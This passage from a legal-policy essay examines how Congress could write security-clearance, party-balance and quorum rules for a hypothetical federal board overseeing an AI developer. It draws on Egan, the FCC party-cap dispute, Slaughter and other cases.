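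The rule has not kept Cao from doing the job, however. Barrett notes that he had been acting secretary since April. FEMA's expertise requirement likewise has not prevented an acting official from running the agency.

A waiver for one person adds one name to the people the President may appoint, and he can still choose someone else, so it does not amount to legislative designation. Waivers become dangerous when combined with a very strict rule. If Congress barred everyone who had ever worked for an AI company and then waived the bar only for people it liked, it would in practice decide which experienced candidates the President could appoint. A drafter should therefore check whether a clause leaves enough candidates without any waivers.

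Congress can also waive a rule without naming anyone. In 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service, it suspended the requirement that NASA's deputy head be a civilian for the rest of the fiscal year. President George W. Bush nominated a serving Marine officer, but withdrew the nomination when important senators objected to the precedent. He then nominated a civilian, whom the Senate confirmed. Such a waiver interferes less with the President's choice, because Congress doesn't specify a nominee and the Senate judges the President's pick in the usual way.

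A President may seek a waiver without accepting that the rule binds him. In Barshefsky's case, the President took one even after the government's own lawyers had told him he did not need it, perhaps because that was easier than a fight with the Senate. The waivers that Truman, Trump and Biden sought from Congress for their Defense Secretaries are therefore some evidence, but not proof, that they thought they needed them.

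### The problem with security clearances

The President controls who can meet a clearance requirement, even though it looks stricter than an experience requirement. The main case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a civilian laborer at a base in Washington State that serviced nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose some of it, and his past drinking. Every job at the base required a clearance, so he lost his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals.

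The Supreme Court ruled against Egan, 5–3. It held that the board could review whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and whether the Navy had followed the right procedures, but not whether Egan deserved the clearance. The Court said the President's power to control access to secrets comes from his role as Commander in Chief and does not depend on a grant from Congress. It added that courts are reluctant to interfere in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

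If an AI statute says that every member "shall hold a Top Secret clearance", the President can widen the field of candidates by ordering clearances for people he wants. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump ordered immediate temporary clearances for White House staff who were still waiting for investigations. The President can also narrow the field by having clearances revoked. That March, Trump told agencies to revoke the clearances of Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton, Liz Cheney and others.

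The requirement therefore does little to limit the President's choice, which makes it fairly easy to defend under the Appointments Clause but a poor safeguard against a bad nominee. It mainly restricts the Senate and later critics of the board, because officials can say a candidate lacks a clearance and keep the reasons secret.

A greater danger arises after the appointment. If members must keep a clearance to stay in office, revoking it could empty a seat. After *Slaughter* the President can usually dismiss a member anyway, but an open dismissal hurts him politically, whereas a revoked clearance looks like a neutral security decision. Revocation would matter even more if the AI board had an exception like the Federal Reserve's. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court said that the President had to give a governor notice and a chance to respond before removing her, and revoking a clearance might get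 around that protection. *Egan* does not settle whether a court would allow this, since the case involved an employee's appeal rather than the removal of a Senate-confirmed officer.

The exact wording changes both who can be nominated and what happens later:

| Wording | Who could be nominated | Effect of losing approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Holds a clearance" | Mostly current officials, military personnel and contractors | Might vacate the seat if the rule continues after appointment |
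| "Is eligible for a clearance" | Anyone the executive branch would approve | Might vacate the seat if the rule continues after appointment |
| "Is eligible for a clearance when appointed" | Anyone the executive branch would approve | The member keeps the seat but may lose access to secrets |
| No clearance rule | Anyone who meets the other requirements | The member keeps the seat but may lose access to secrets |

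Requiring that an appointee "holds" a security clearance is the worst choice, because people cannot apply for one without an agency or contractor to sponsor them. Several million people have a clearance, but a university researcher who has spent a career testing AI systems probably does not. Requiring only that an appointee be "eligible" for one would allow that researcher to be considered, though the executive branch would still decide who is eligible. This wording solves the shortage of candidates without reducing the President's control.

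The safest approach is to leave clearances out of the membership clause. Congress could instead require nominees to consent to a background investigation and to discuss the results with the Senate committee in private. It could also state that losing access to classified information does not end a member's term. The President could still revoke a member's access at any time, which would leave the member unable to read some of the board's papers.

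Congress might try to solve this by giving board members access to classified material because of their office. Members of Congress and federal judges already have such access without the ordinary clearance process. The phrase "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise" in *Egan* gives this idea some support, but the executive branch would answer that the opinion also based the President's control of secrets on the Constitution. A drafter therefore cannot count on such a clause to keep the board working.

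### Whether security powers strengthen the President's case

The President's lawyers would argue that Congress has less freedom to set qualifications when an office involves foreign affairs or the military. In 1996 the Office of Legal Counsel called the Trade Representative rule "particularly egregious" for this reason, quoting *Egan* and several other decisions on the President's leading role in foreign policy.

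Those quotations support a general presidential role, but none concerns qualifications for an office. *Egan* was about a laborer's security clearance. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court held that only the President may decide which foreign governments the United States recognizes, but it declined to give him unlimited control over foreign affairs. The Constitution also gives Congress powers over foreign commerce and the armed forces.

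The Defense Secretary rule is the best evidence from practice that Congress may set qualifications for national-security posts. Few officers work more closely with the Commander in Chief, yet Congress has restricted who may hold the post since it created the office. The rule also excludes many people with recent experience of high command, an exclusion that the 1996 opinion would seem to forbid. This history does not prove that the rule is valid, because no court has tested it and, in *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court gave little weight to long practice. But anyone who argues that Congress cannot set any qualifications for officers with security duties has to explain why Presidents have gone to Congress for waivers.

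For an AI board, the strength of the objection would depend on what its members do. Protecting a company's models from theft has little to do with diplomacy. Deciding which allies may use those models has much more to do with it, and commanding a military operation that uses them would be closer still to the President's own powers. An experience requirement for one seat should survive if the board only protects models from theft. Strict rules for every seat would be much harder to defend if the board also negotiated with foreign governments.

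### A sample clause

The following wording covers experience, citizenship, foreign ties and military status, and keeps clearances out of the qualifications:

> One member must have at least five years' experience in protecting sensitive technology from foreign governments, assessing foreign technical threats, or overseeing the military use of technology. Work in government, the armed forces, industry or research counts equally. Every member must be a United States citizen and, while serving, must not accept payment or instructions from a foreign government. No more than two members may have been on active duty as commissioned officers in the seven years before their appointment. Losing access to classified information does not by itself end a member's term.

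The citizenship and foreign-payment rules should raise few problems under *Myers*. Like the rule for AI safety experts, the experience rule is vulnerable under the minimum-capacity test because it applies to only one seat. Congress could respond by giving that member a specific duty, such as reviewing the developer's defenses against theft before each release.

The limit on recent officers could cause disputes about reservists who had served briefly on active duty. Congress could count only officers of the regular forces, as it does for the Secretary of Defense, but a reservist who had just spent three years at the Pentagon would escape the limit. It could instead count anyone who had served more than a year on active duty during the seven years, which would cover that reservist but not one called up for a few weeks after a hurricane.

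## Writing a party-balance rule and anticipating how Presidents avoid it

The sample security clause limits recent military officers to two of an AI board's seats and sets no rule for who fills the others. Since at least 1882, Congress has used much the same kind of limit for members of any one political party.

### How party caps spread

*Partisan Balance With Bite* (Feinstein and Hemel, 2018) traces federal party-balance rules back to the Edmunds Anti-Polygamy Act of 1882. The act barred polygamists in Utah from voting or running for office and created a five-member commission to enforce the ban, with no more than three members from one party. Congress set similar caps for the Civil Service Commission in 1883 and for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, in 1887. Reformers were then campaigning against handing out government jobs as political rewards, which may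 explain the timing. But Congress barely discussed the caps, and its reasons remain obscure.

The next wave came in Woodrow Wilson's first term, when Congress created five major agencies with party caps, including the FTC in 1914. Senators said the caps would make agencies less partisan and more expert, but did not explain how. Feinstein and Hemel count at least forty bodies that Congress created with such caps over about a century.

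Some of these bodies run businesses. One of Wilson's five, the US Shipping Board, soon built and operated a merchant fleet through a government corporation. No more than five of the Postal Service's nine presidentially appointed governors may be adherents of the same party. Congress also capped the number of members from one party among the President's appointees to Amtrak's board and on the board of the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports. These boards are closer precedents for an AI board than the FTC is, because their members oversee a business.

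None of these caps reserves a seat for the opposition. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, has five seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. A Republican President could fill it with three Republicans and two independents or Libertarians. The statutes name neither major party, as Kelliher points out in Notice & Comment, although people often speak of "Democratic seats" and "Republican seats" on such commissions. The cap in the Sanders bill works the same way.

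### A fixed number or a formula

Congress usually writes a party cap as a number. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, has five seats. According to the CFTC's *Chairman & Commissioners* page, no more than three members "at any one time" may come from the same party.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, also once had a numerical cap, which allowed at most four of its seven members to come from one party. When Congress changed the commission's size in 1982, it replaced the number with a formula. The U.S. Code's *Federal Communications Commission* section now sets the maximum from one party at "the least number of commissioners which constitutes a majority of the full membership".

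When every seat is full, the two wordings set the same cap, since the smallest majority of five is three and the smallest majority of seven is four. Vacancies make the formula ambiguous. If "full membership" means the number of seats Congress created, the cap on a five-seat board stays at three. If it means the commissioners in office, the cap shrinks as members leave, because it would be the smallest whole number greater than *n*/2, where *n* is the number in office.

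This table gives the most members that one party could have under each approach:

| Members in office | Five seats, fixed cap of three | Five seats, shrinking cap | Seven seats, fixed cap of four | Seven seats, shrinking cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | – | – | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | All 4 | 3 |
| 3 | All 3 | 2 | All 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Both | Both | Both | Both |

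A fixed cap of four members per party on a seven-member AI board would let a President fill four seats from one party and leave the other three empty. If the statute set the quorum at a simple majority of the seven seats, those four could make every decision. A shrinking cap, which limits each party to a bare majority of the members then serving, would require at least one member from outside that party on a board of three or four, and two on a board of five. It would not protect a board of two, because a majority of two is both members.

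### The dispute over an all-Republican FCC

The FCC's formula came into dispute in late 2026. The commission had two Republicans, one Democrat (Anna Gomez) and two empty seats. It needs three members for a quorum, so firing Gomez would have left it unable to act. President Trump then nominated a third Republican, Danielle Thumann Severs. If the Senate confirmed her, he could fire Gomez and the commission would still have a quorum.

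Gomez's term had expired in June, but a holdover provision allowed her to stay until the end of 2027 (Stine, 2026, *Senator Asks If All-GOP FCC Would Violate Federal Law*). On September 24, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote to her about what would happen if she were gone. He asked for her legal view but did not ask the FCC to do anything (Keith, 2026, *Wyden*).

Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Warns an All-Republican FCC Could Violate Federal Law* (2026), a press release of September 25, sets out his argument:

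1. Before 1982 the FCC had a numerical cap, like those that Congress has used for the Securities and Exchange Commission and other bodies.
2. In 1982 Congress considered a number for the smaller FCC and rejected it in favor of the formula. In the same bill it kept a number for the Interstate Commerce Commission.
3. When Congress changes its wording, or uses different wording in related provisions, courts presume that it meant something different.
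4. The formula must therefore do something that a number would not. Wyden concludes that it requires political balance at any size at which the FCC can operate, so that only two of three commissioners may belong to one party.

On this reading, the FCC would comply with the law once Severs was confirmed, with three Republicans among its four members, but would break it as soon as Trump fired Gomez, leaving only Republicans. Wyden warned that every license renewal and equipment certification from an all-Republican commission would be "legally defective".

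The contrary reading relies on the word "full". The FCC section provides that the commission "shall be composed of five commissioners", so its full membership is most naturally five, however many are in office. "Full" would be an odd word to add if Congress had meant the commissioners then serving. The section also provides that no vacancy "shall impair the right of the remaining commissioners" to use all the commission's powers, which is hard to reconcile with a rule under which a departure could invalidate the commission's actions.

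Congress may also have had an innocent reason for the 1982 change, which was convenience. It amended the FCC section twice that September, in acts dated five days apart, while it was changing the number of seats, and a formula adjusts automatically when that number changes. Defenders of the FCC's independence have read the rule as a plain number too. Gaffney (2025), in an opening statement on Senator Richard Blumenthal's website, describes it as "No more than three commissioners" from one party.

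Wyden's reading would also have awkward results. If Gomez resigned after Severs joined, her resignation alone would put the three Republicans over the limit. The statute does not specify which of them would have to leave. A minority member could in effect shut down the commission by quitting.

The contrary reading seems stronger. Wyden's third step is a real rule of interpretation, but it only creates a presumption, and the word "full" and the vacancy clause both count against that presumption. His reading would better serve the purpose of a party cap, though, and a drafter who wants that result can settle the dispute by writing "a majority of the members then in office," or can choose the opposite result by writing "a majority of the seats created by this Act."

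Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee had been trying to prevent the problem by political means since April 2025. The committee's *Democratic Calls for Bipartisan FCC Nominations* (2026) lists their demands that the Senate pair Republican nominees with Democratic ones. Senator Amy Klobuchar, for example, doubted she would support Olivia Trusty, an earlier Republican nominee, on the Senate floor unless a Democratic nominee had advanced.

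On November 18, 2026, the committee's Democrats boycotted the vote on Severs, and the Republicans sent her nomination to the full Senate. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair, correctly said that nothing in the law requires nominees to move in pairs (Mollenkamp, 2026, *FCC pick advanced by Senate Commerce after Democratic boycott*).

### When a member's party counts

A drafter also has to say when to measure party membership, as the US Commission on Civil Rights illustrates. The Commission investigates and reports but cannot bind anyone. The President appoints four of its eight members and congressional leaders appoint the other four. No more than four members "shall at any one time be of the same political party".

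In 2003 and 2004, two Republican members of the Civil Rights Commission changed their registration to independent. If they no longer counted as Republicans, President George W. Bush could appoint two more Republicans. In *Political Balance Requirement for the Civil Rights Commission*, an opinion for the Office of Legal Counsel, Levin (2004) concluded that the President should look at the other members' affiliation on the day he appoints someone new. Feinstein and Hemel report that after Bush's appointments, six of the eight members were Republicans or had recently been Republicans.

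Levin relied on a contrast between two phrases in the statute, "appointed from" and "at any one time". Each of the two congressional leaders picks two members, and no more than one of those two may be "appointed from the same political party". Levin read "appointed from" as applying only on the day of appointment, and "at any one time" as applying throughout a member's service. He did not say what should happen if a sitting member switched parties and pushed the total over four.

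Each wording leaves a different gap. Suppose an AI board already has four Republicans:

- Under "at any one time", one of the four could become an independent and free a place for a fifth Republican. But a new member who joined as an independent could not later become a Republican without breaking the cap.
- Under "appointed from", a sitting member's switch would free no place, since that member was a Republican when appointed. But a lifelong Republican could become an independent shortly before appointment and rejoin the party the next day.

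Kelliher calls this second trick a "midnight conversion". He writes that party affiliation matters only at nomination. That is true of some statutes but, on Levin's reading, not of those that say "at any one time".

A drafter can close both gaps by treating people as members of any party they belonged to at any time from three years before nomination until they left the board. The clause would also need a rule for a sitting member who joined a party that already had four members on the board. The simplest rule would let everyone stay but bar further appointments from that party until its number fell below four.

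Party membership is also difficult to prove because many states do not register voters by party. Besides registration, the clause could count having run as the party's candidate or held a position in its organization. It should probably not count donations, since people sometimes donate to both parties.

### Ways round the cap

Before 2025, critics mostly worried that a President would choose members of the other party who agreed with him. According to a 1976 staff report for the Senate Commerce Committee, Presidents of both parties had failed to name "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other party. President Nixon's appointees to the FCC included James Quello, a Democrat who had given $1,100 to Nixon's 1972 reelection campaign. In 1993, Senator Bob Dole accused President Clinton of appointing "Clinton Republicans".

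Presidents could also get around a party cap by naming friendly independents, but they have seldom done so. Feinstein and Hemel examined 216 appointments between 1979 and 2014 in which a cap stopped the President from naming someone from his own party. Only seven went to independents. Three of the seven were former aides to Republican senators, chosen by Democratic Presidents, so they were unlikely to be covert allies of the President. Another was Mary Schapiro, whom Ronald Reagan put on the Securities and Exchange Commission and two Democratic Presidents later chose to lead agencies. The Civil Rights Commission was the only body where Presidents repeatedly used friendly independents.

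A President can also get around a party-balance rule by leaving the other party's seats on a board empty, which is easier than finding a friendly outsider to fill them. Feinstein and Hemel warned in 2018 that a President could fill his own party's seats quickly and stall on the rest. In March 2025, a reporter asked White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt whether President Trump would appoint Democrats to such boards, and she answered "No" (Washington Times, 2025). William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the paper that the administration was attacking only the limits on firing people, not the party rules. It had little reason to attack the party rules, because it could obey every cap and still exclude the other party.

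The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, illustrates the change. No more than three of its six members may belong to one party. For years, Presidents filled the other party's vacancies from lists that its congressional leaders provided, according to Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*. This was only a custom, and in 2026 Trump nominated two Republicans and no Democrats, to which Senator Padilla objected in *Padilla, Schumer, Colleagues Blast Trump for Nominating Only Republican Commissioners*.

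**Dismissal.** A President can also get around a cap by firing the other party's members, as Sotomayor warned in *Slaughter*. Trump had done this at several agencies before the decision. In 2025 he removed Ellen Weintraub, becoming the first President to fire an FEC commissioner from the opposing party. That May he removed all three Democrats from the five-member Consumer Product Safety Commission. One of the two Republicans later resigned, leaving Peter Feldman to run the commission alone. It has continued to issue safety standards and settle cases.

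The first removals to rely on *Slaughter* came within two weeks of the ruling. On July 10, 2026, the White House confirmed that Trump had removed both Democrats from the Election Assistance Commission, which gives states election grants and oversees the testing of voting systems. ABC7 Chicago's *Donald Trump ousts election commission members* (2026) quotes the White House as saying, "The Slaughter decision gives the President precedence to do so." One of the commission's two Republicans had left earlier in the year and the other resigned, leaving all four seats empty.

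An outgoing President can also use dismissal. Kelliher describes one firing the other party's members in the last days of an administration. The successor would then inherit a board made up entirely of opponents, and firing them could leave the board without a quorum for months.

### What a quorum can add

Whether a President will fire members from outside the President's party depends partly on the quorum. Some commissions have no fixed quorum, or require only a majority of the members in office, so a single remaining member can act alone. Kelliher notes that the CFTC has operated with one member for more than a year. If a commission needs three members for a quorum, a President who wants it to keep working may have to retain some members from outside the party, as Trump did at the FCC.

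For a seven-member AI board with a fixed cap of four members from any one party, Congress could set the quorum at five so that four members of one party could never act alone. A President who wanted the developer to release models would have to nominate at least one person from outside that party and keep that person in office.

The drawback is that a minority can stop the board by staying away. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee tried this in November. A Democratic staffer told reporters that the committee was working under old rules, which required at least one member of the minority party to be present. The Republicans voted anyway, and it may take a ruling on the Senate floor to settle whether the vote counted. A company could not wait for such a ruling every time it needed to pay for computers or replace an executive.

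It would be better to require five members only for a few major decisions, such as approving a new model's release, and let four handle routine business. This combines the points about numbers, timing and quorum:

> No more than four members may belong to the same political party. A person belongs to a party for this purpose if, at any time from three years before nomination until the end of service, the person was registered with it, ran for office as its candidate or held a position in its organization. Four members constitute a quorum, but the Board may approve the release of a model only if at least five members take part.

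A President could still satisfy this clause by appointing a long-standing independent who agreed with him. He could also fire every outsider if he accepted that this would stop releases, which a President hostile to the developer might want. Reserving three seats for the other party would keep friendly independents out of those seats, but it would also restrict the President's choice more and make the constitutional objections to party rules harder to answer.

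Congress cannot easily force a President to fill the remaining seats. Kelliher thinks a law requiring timely nominations would probably be vetoed or struck down as unconstitutional. The Senate has more leverage, because it can refuse to confirm a President's allies unless he also nominates people from the other party. According to *Dismantling Independence*, Piper's study for the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, about 90 percent of FEC members confirmed through 2020 were paired this way. Kelliher expects pairing to work best when the President's opponents control the Senate, as Democrats will from January 2027.

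### Whether party caps change anything

A party cap would have little purpose if appointees from the other party were usually the President's allies. Feinstein and Hemel tested whether they were, using data on 23 agencies across six presidencies, from 1979 to 2014. All the agencies had a statutory cap except the National Labor Relations Board, which followed a firm custom instead.

Feinstein and Hemel used campaign donations. A public database gives each donor a score from −2 for the most liberal to 2 for the most conservative, based on the candidates and groups the donor supported and who else supported them. Feinstein and Hemel found scores for 578 of 722 appointees, or 80 percent, and compared the appointees from the President's own party with those from the other party.

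Under Presidents of both parties, Democratic appointees were more liberal than Republican appointees. This gap was modest at first and grew from the mid-1990s. Carter often appointed moderate Republicans, and Reagan and George H. W. Bush often appointed centrist or conservative Democrats. Clinton and Obama mostly appointed quite conservative Republicans, and George W. Bush appointed quite liberal Democrats.

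Feinstein and Hemel considered two explanations for the gap. Opponents in the Senate might force the President to choose real members of their party, or he might have trouble finding qualified people in that party who agreed with him. If the Senate mattered most, the gap should have been widest when the other party controlled the Senate, but they found no such pattern. The growth of the gap fits the second explanation, because liberal Republicans and conservative Democrats became rarer over the same years. Qualification requirements for an AI board would shrink the pool further. A President looking for a sympathetic member of the other party with years of experience testing AI systems might find nobody.

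Donations are an imperfect measure of belief, since people also give to gain access to politicians. The fifth of appointees missing from the data may also have been less partisan than the rest. But Daniel Ho's 2007 study of FCC votes, which Feinstein and Hemel summarize, supports the same conclusion. It found that most commissioners from the opposing party voted like other members of their party. Clinton appointed the most conservative commissioner, a Republican, and Republican Presidents appointed the three most liberal, all Democrats.

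These findings cover the people Presidents chose when they filled seats, so they are little help in predicting what happens when a President leaves seats empty. By early 2026, according to Piper, 23 of the 33 full-time federal boards and commissions had some kind of party-balance rule, and nearly 40 percent of those 23 had no Democratic members. Trump had fired or tried to fire 16 Democrats on 11 of these boards, and over the same period the Senate had confirmed 12 new Republicans and no Democrats. Piper made this count before *Slaughter* and the July removals, so it does not show how Presidents will behave after the ruling.

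A party cap used to make it easier for a new President to gain a majority. Without a cap, an outgoing President could leave seven opponents on a seven-member board, and the new President would have to replace four of them. With a cap of four and the other three seats held by the new President's party, replacing one opponent would be enough. Feinstein and Hemel therefore argued that effective caps are less threatening to Presidents than they seem. That argument is weaker now that a President can fire opponents before their terms end.

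Even a genuine member of the other party may have little influence on the board. Benjamin Cavataro and Todd Phillips interviewed 24 current and former officials who had served at 15 multimember agencies between the 1990s and 2025, according to their summary on Legal Theory Blog (*Cavataro & Phillips on Associate Commissioners*, 2026). Most commissions had strong chairs who controlled the agenda and the staff. Ordinary members, including those from the minority party, could still influence results by negotiating, publishing separate statements, and shaping budgets and long-term plans. Their influence depended on the chair's style and on getting information in time.

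Former commissioners may overestimate their own importance, and all those interviewed had served before *Slaughter*. A member who can be fired for dissenting may dissent less often. But the point about information is plausible and useful to a drafter. If the chair of an AI board controlled the developer's staff, the other members might learn of a dangerous test result only when it was time to vote. Cavataro and Phillips recommend narrowing the information gap between chairs and other members, training new members better, and changing the Sunshine Act, which requires such bodies to hold many meetings in public. For an AI board, Congress could give every member direct access to safety evaluations and to the people who ran them, and require the board to publish any member's dissent from a release unless it contained classified information.

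## Judging whether a party-balance rule is constitutional

Congress has capped party membership on federal boards since 1882, but no federal court appears to have decided whether such a cap violates the Appointments Clause. The case that came closest to deciding the question was a dispute over the cost of two mailings.

### The National Rifle Association's challenge

In 1988 the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA) paid $415,744.72 for letters asking members to give to the NRA's political action committee. The committee repaid the money in August but ran short before the November elections, and the lobbying arm returned the same sum in October. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) treated the October payment as an illegal corporate contribution and sued. According to the FEC's account, a district court imposed a $40,000 penalty in 1991.

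The NRA argued that the FEC had no power to sue, partly because no more than three of its six voting members may belong to one party. The NRA claimed that this cap limited the President's power to nominate. The district court refused to consider the argument because the NRA was asserting the President's rights, not its own.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, was more willing to hear complaints about the FEC's structure. In *Federal Election Com'n v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1993), it held that someone facing a penalty need not show that a properly constituted agency would have treated them better. It considered two of the NRA's complaints on their merits. It rejected the claim that the FEC was too independent of the President, but agreed that two officials of Congress could not sit on the FEC, even as nonvoting members, and reversed the penalty.

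The court treated the challenge to the party cap differently, calling it nonjusticiable, or unsuitable for a court to decide. It reasoned that the Senate's power to reject nominees, not the statute, arguably limited the President. As the FEC quotes the opinion, "without the statute the President could have appointed exactly the same members". The FEC asked the Supreme Court to review the case, but the Court dismissed the petition in December 1994 because the FEC had filed it without proper authorization.

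Supporters of party caps therefore cannot cite the case as approval. The court's reasoning is also open to question. A President may nominate members of the other party because the law requires it, and senators may insist on it for the same reason, so it is hard to separate the statute's effect from the Senate's. The reasoning would be weaker still if a President said publicly whom he had wanted to appoint and that only the cap had stopped him. A company penalized by an AI board could then point to a choice that the statute had changed.

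### Whether party has anything to do with the job

Taft approved only "reasonable and relevant" qualifications, and belonging to a party does not help anyone judge a safety evaluation. A cap can also exclude a highly qualified candidate because four people from the same party already sit on the board. If one of them resigned, the candidate would become eligible with the same qualifications as before. The objection is even stronger under the minimum-capacity test, since Democrats and Republicans are equally capable of doing the work.

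A party cap can be defended as a rule about the whole board, since some boards need members from different parties to do their work properly. The Supreme Court gave an example in *Branti v. Finkel* (1980), a case about the firing of public defenders. If a state requires two election judges from different parties to supervise each polling place, a Republican judge who becomes a Democrat can no longer fill the Republican's place, however competent.

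The FEC is a federal version of the same arrangement, since it polices the money that both parties raise and spend. It needs votes from members of more than one party to act on enforcement matters. Campaign finance reformers blame this requirement for the FEC's frequent deadlocks, but Executive Functions observes that the parties value the power to check each other.

How well this reply works for an AI board depends on the board's duties. Party balance is relevant if the board decides how the developer's models answer questions about candidates, or whether to give investigators the conversations a President's critics have had with those models. It has little to do with choosing a chip supplier or setting researchers' pay. Congress could tie party balance more closely to the board's work by giving the board an express duty to keep the models from favoring a party, and by explaining in the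 statute why members from one party should not carry out that duty alone.

Rewording the clause would help much less. An early version of the 1997 law on appeals judges told the President to appoint a judge from every state. *All the President's Men* recounts that the enacted version dropped the reference to the President and said only that each court "shall" have a judge from each state it covers. Party caps are usually worded the same way, describing the board without ordering the President to do anything. But the President has the same choices under either wording, so a court that objected to one would probably object to the other.

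A cap easily satisfies Taft's other limit, since tens of millions of people remain eligible whichever party has filled its share. The pool could become too small only if Congress also imposed demanding expertise requirements for the same seats.

### Whether a cap forces opponents on the President

Krotoszynski, Hodge and Wintermyer made the fullest academic case against party caps in *Partisan Balance Requirements in the Age of New Formalism* (2015), eleven years before *Slaughter*. They acknowledged that courts and most scholars had long assumed caps were valid, but thought a then-recent Supreme Court decision had put that assumption in doubt.

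*Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned a board that oversees auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could remove the board's members only for cause, and the Supreme Court assumed that the President could remove the SEC's commissioners only for cause as well. The Court held that these two layers of protection left the President with too little control. Krotoszynski and colleagues called the combination of a party cap and for-cause protection "a bridge too far". They argued that it is at least as bad as two layers of for-cause protection, because the President must appoint political opponents and then cannot dismiss them without cause.

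*Slaughter* ends removal protection for any board that exercises executive power. Many boards' statutes never provided it. The Washington Times reported that only eleven of the 23 agencies in Feinstein and Hemel's study had it.

The remaining objection is much weaker. In *Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court quotes President Ulysses S. Grant, who was objecting to a law that required the Senate's consent to most dismissals: "What faith can an Executive put in officials forced upon him?" A President who can dismiss an opponent at any time has less reason to ask that question. An ordinary cap also does not require him to appoint an opponent, since he can choose an independent or leave the seat empty.

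But a party cap still limits whom the President can appoint, even when he can remove members at will. If an AI board already has four members of his party and he fires a member from outside it, he cannot give the seat to a fifth. Some statutes go further than a cap. The SEC's, for example, requires the President to alternate between members of different parties as nearly as may be practicable. A rule that reserved three seats for the other major party would let him fill those seats only with opponents.

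A party cap that a President can satisfy by leaving seats empty is fairly easy to defend because it constrains him so little. Alternation, reserved seats and special quorums make it harder for him to avoid appointing people from outside his party, but each gives a challenger more grounds to argue that the rule is unconstitutional.

Krotoszynski and colleagues also wrote that the "entire purpose" of fixed terms, party caps and removal limits is to make officers less accountable to the President. Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent in *Free Enterprise Fund* likewise listed bipartisan membership among the signs of an independent agency. This purpose matters more since *Slaughter*, because a challenger could now argue that the Supreme Court has rejected independence for agencies with executive power, so a rule designed to produce it should be struck down too.

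A party cap can be useful even if it doesn't make board members independent. A member whom the President can fire at any time can still read test results, question the chair and publish a dissent. The President keeps control but would find it harder to secretly use the developer for his party's benefit. Congress should give preventing such secret use as its reason for the cap, and avoid describing the board as independent.

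### Whether limits on appointment fall with limits on removal

While *Slaughter* was pending, Democrat Caroline Crenshaw left the SEC, which then had two empty seats. The statute allows at most three of its five members to come from one party. Sharfman and Morgan, in *The President Is Not Required to Appoint Officers of the Opposing Party*, argued that President Trump could nominate two more Republicans anyway. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

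1. The Constitution gives the executive power to the President alone.
2. Congress therefore cannot limit his power to remove officers who use it.
3. A rule that narrows his choice of officers by party also takes away part of that power.
4. He may therefore ignore the rule.

Sharfman and Morgan correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would accept the second step. The third does not follow from it. In *Myers*, Taft accepted the second step and still allowed qualifications. The third step would also invalidate a citizenship requirement and the First Congress's rule that the Attorney General must be learned in the law, because both narrow the President's choice. Sharfman and Morgan apply their conclusion only to political affiliation, but they do not explain why the other rules would be constitutional.

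A more careful challenger would argue that a party cap, unlike a requirement that appointees have a particular skill, excludes people because too many board members already belong to their party. That party will often be the President's own. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that the President needs officers he can trust, and shared party membership is one of the most common reasons Presidents trust people.

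History also favors this challenger. Defenders of expertise requirements can cite a statute from 1789, but the first party cap dates from 1882. In *Slaughter* the Court gave little weight to a practice that began only five years later, in 1887. Defenders of party caps can answer that national parties had not yet formed in 1789, so the First Congress had no reason to think about balancing them, but they still have no early precedent to cite.

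The lack of an early precedent is probably the most serious weakness of party caps, and it makes them more vulnerable than a modest expertise requirement. They are still easier to defend than removal protection was, because the Constitution divides the power over appointments.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence may give defenders of party-balance rules a little hope. He worried that the ruling would concentrate too much power in the President, and wrote that electoral accountability "cannot be the only thing". But his proposed remedy was for courts to return legislative and judicial powers to Congress and the judiciary, and he did not suggest that members of the other party were an adequate check.

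Joseph Kelliher, the former energy regulator, wrote in Notice & Comment that if courts strike down qualification requirements as an undue burden on the appointment power, similar attacks on party caps could follow. He says the argument about qualifications has already come up over Trump's appointments to the Commission of Fine Arts and the National Capital Planning Commission, which oversee design and planning in Washington. Drafters of an AI statute should therefore watch cases about qualification requirements as closely as those about party caps.

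### The First Amendment and Delaware's courts

The objections so far concern the President's rights, but the First Amendment also protects the candidate. It usually forbids the government from refusing someone a job because of their party. Lawfare quotes an exception from *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990) for jobs in which party affiliation is an "appropriate requirement".

A lawsuit over Delaware's constitution tested the exception. The constitution limited each party to a bare majority of the judges on the state's five main courts. On three of those courts, it also reserved the remaining seats for the other major party, which excluded independents. James Adams, a lawyer who had recently left the Democratic Party to become an independent, sued the governor.

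In 2019 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which includes Delaware, ruled for Adams. It held that judges decide cases and do not make policy for a party, so party affiliation was not an appropriate requirement for them, though two other federal appeals courts had treated judges as policymakers. The Third Circuit also thought the two rules could not be separated, so it struck down both for the three courts.

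The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that ruling in *Carney v. Adams* (2020) without deciding whether either rule was valid, because Adams had not shown that he was "able and ready" to apply for a judgeship. He had not applied in the years when his party membership would have allowed it, and he sued soon after changing his registration. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that a bare-majority limit and a reservation for major parties differ and may need different analysis.

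Adams sued again, and in 2023 the governor settled by agreeing not to enforce the major-party rule, which excluded independents. The bare-majority limit, which resembles a federal party cap, remained. The settlement is weak evidence of what the First Amendment requires, since the governor may simply have wanted to end the case.

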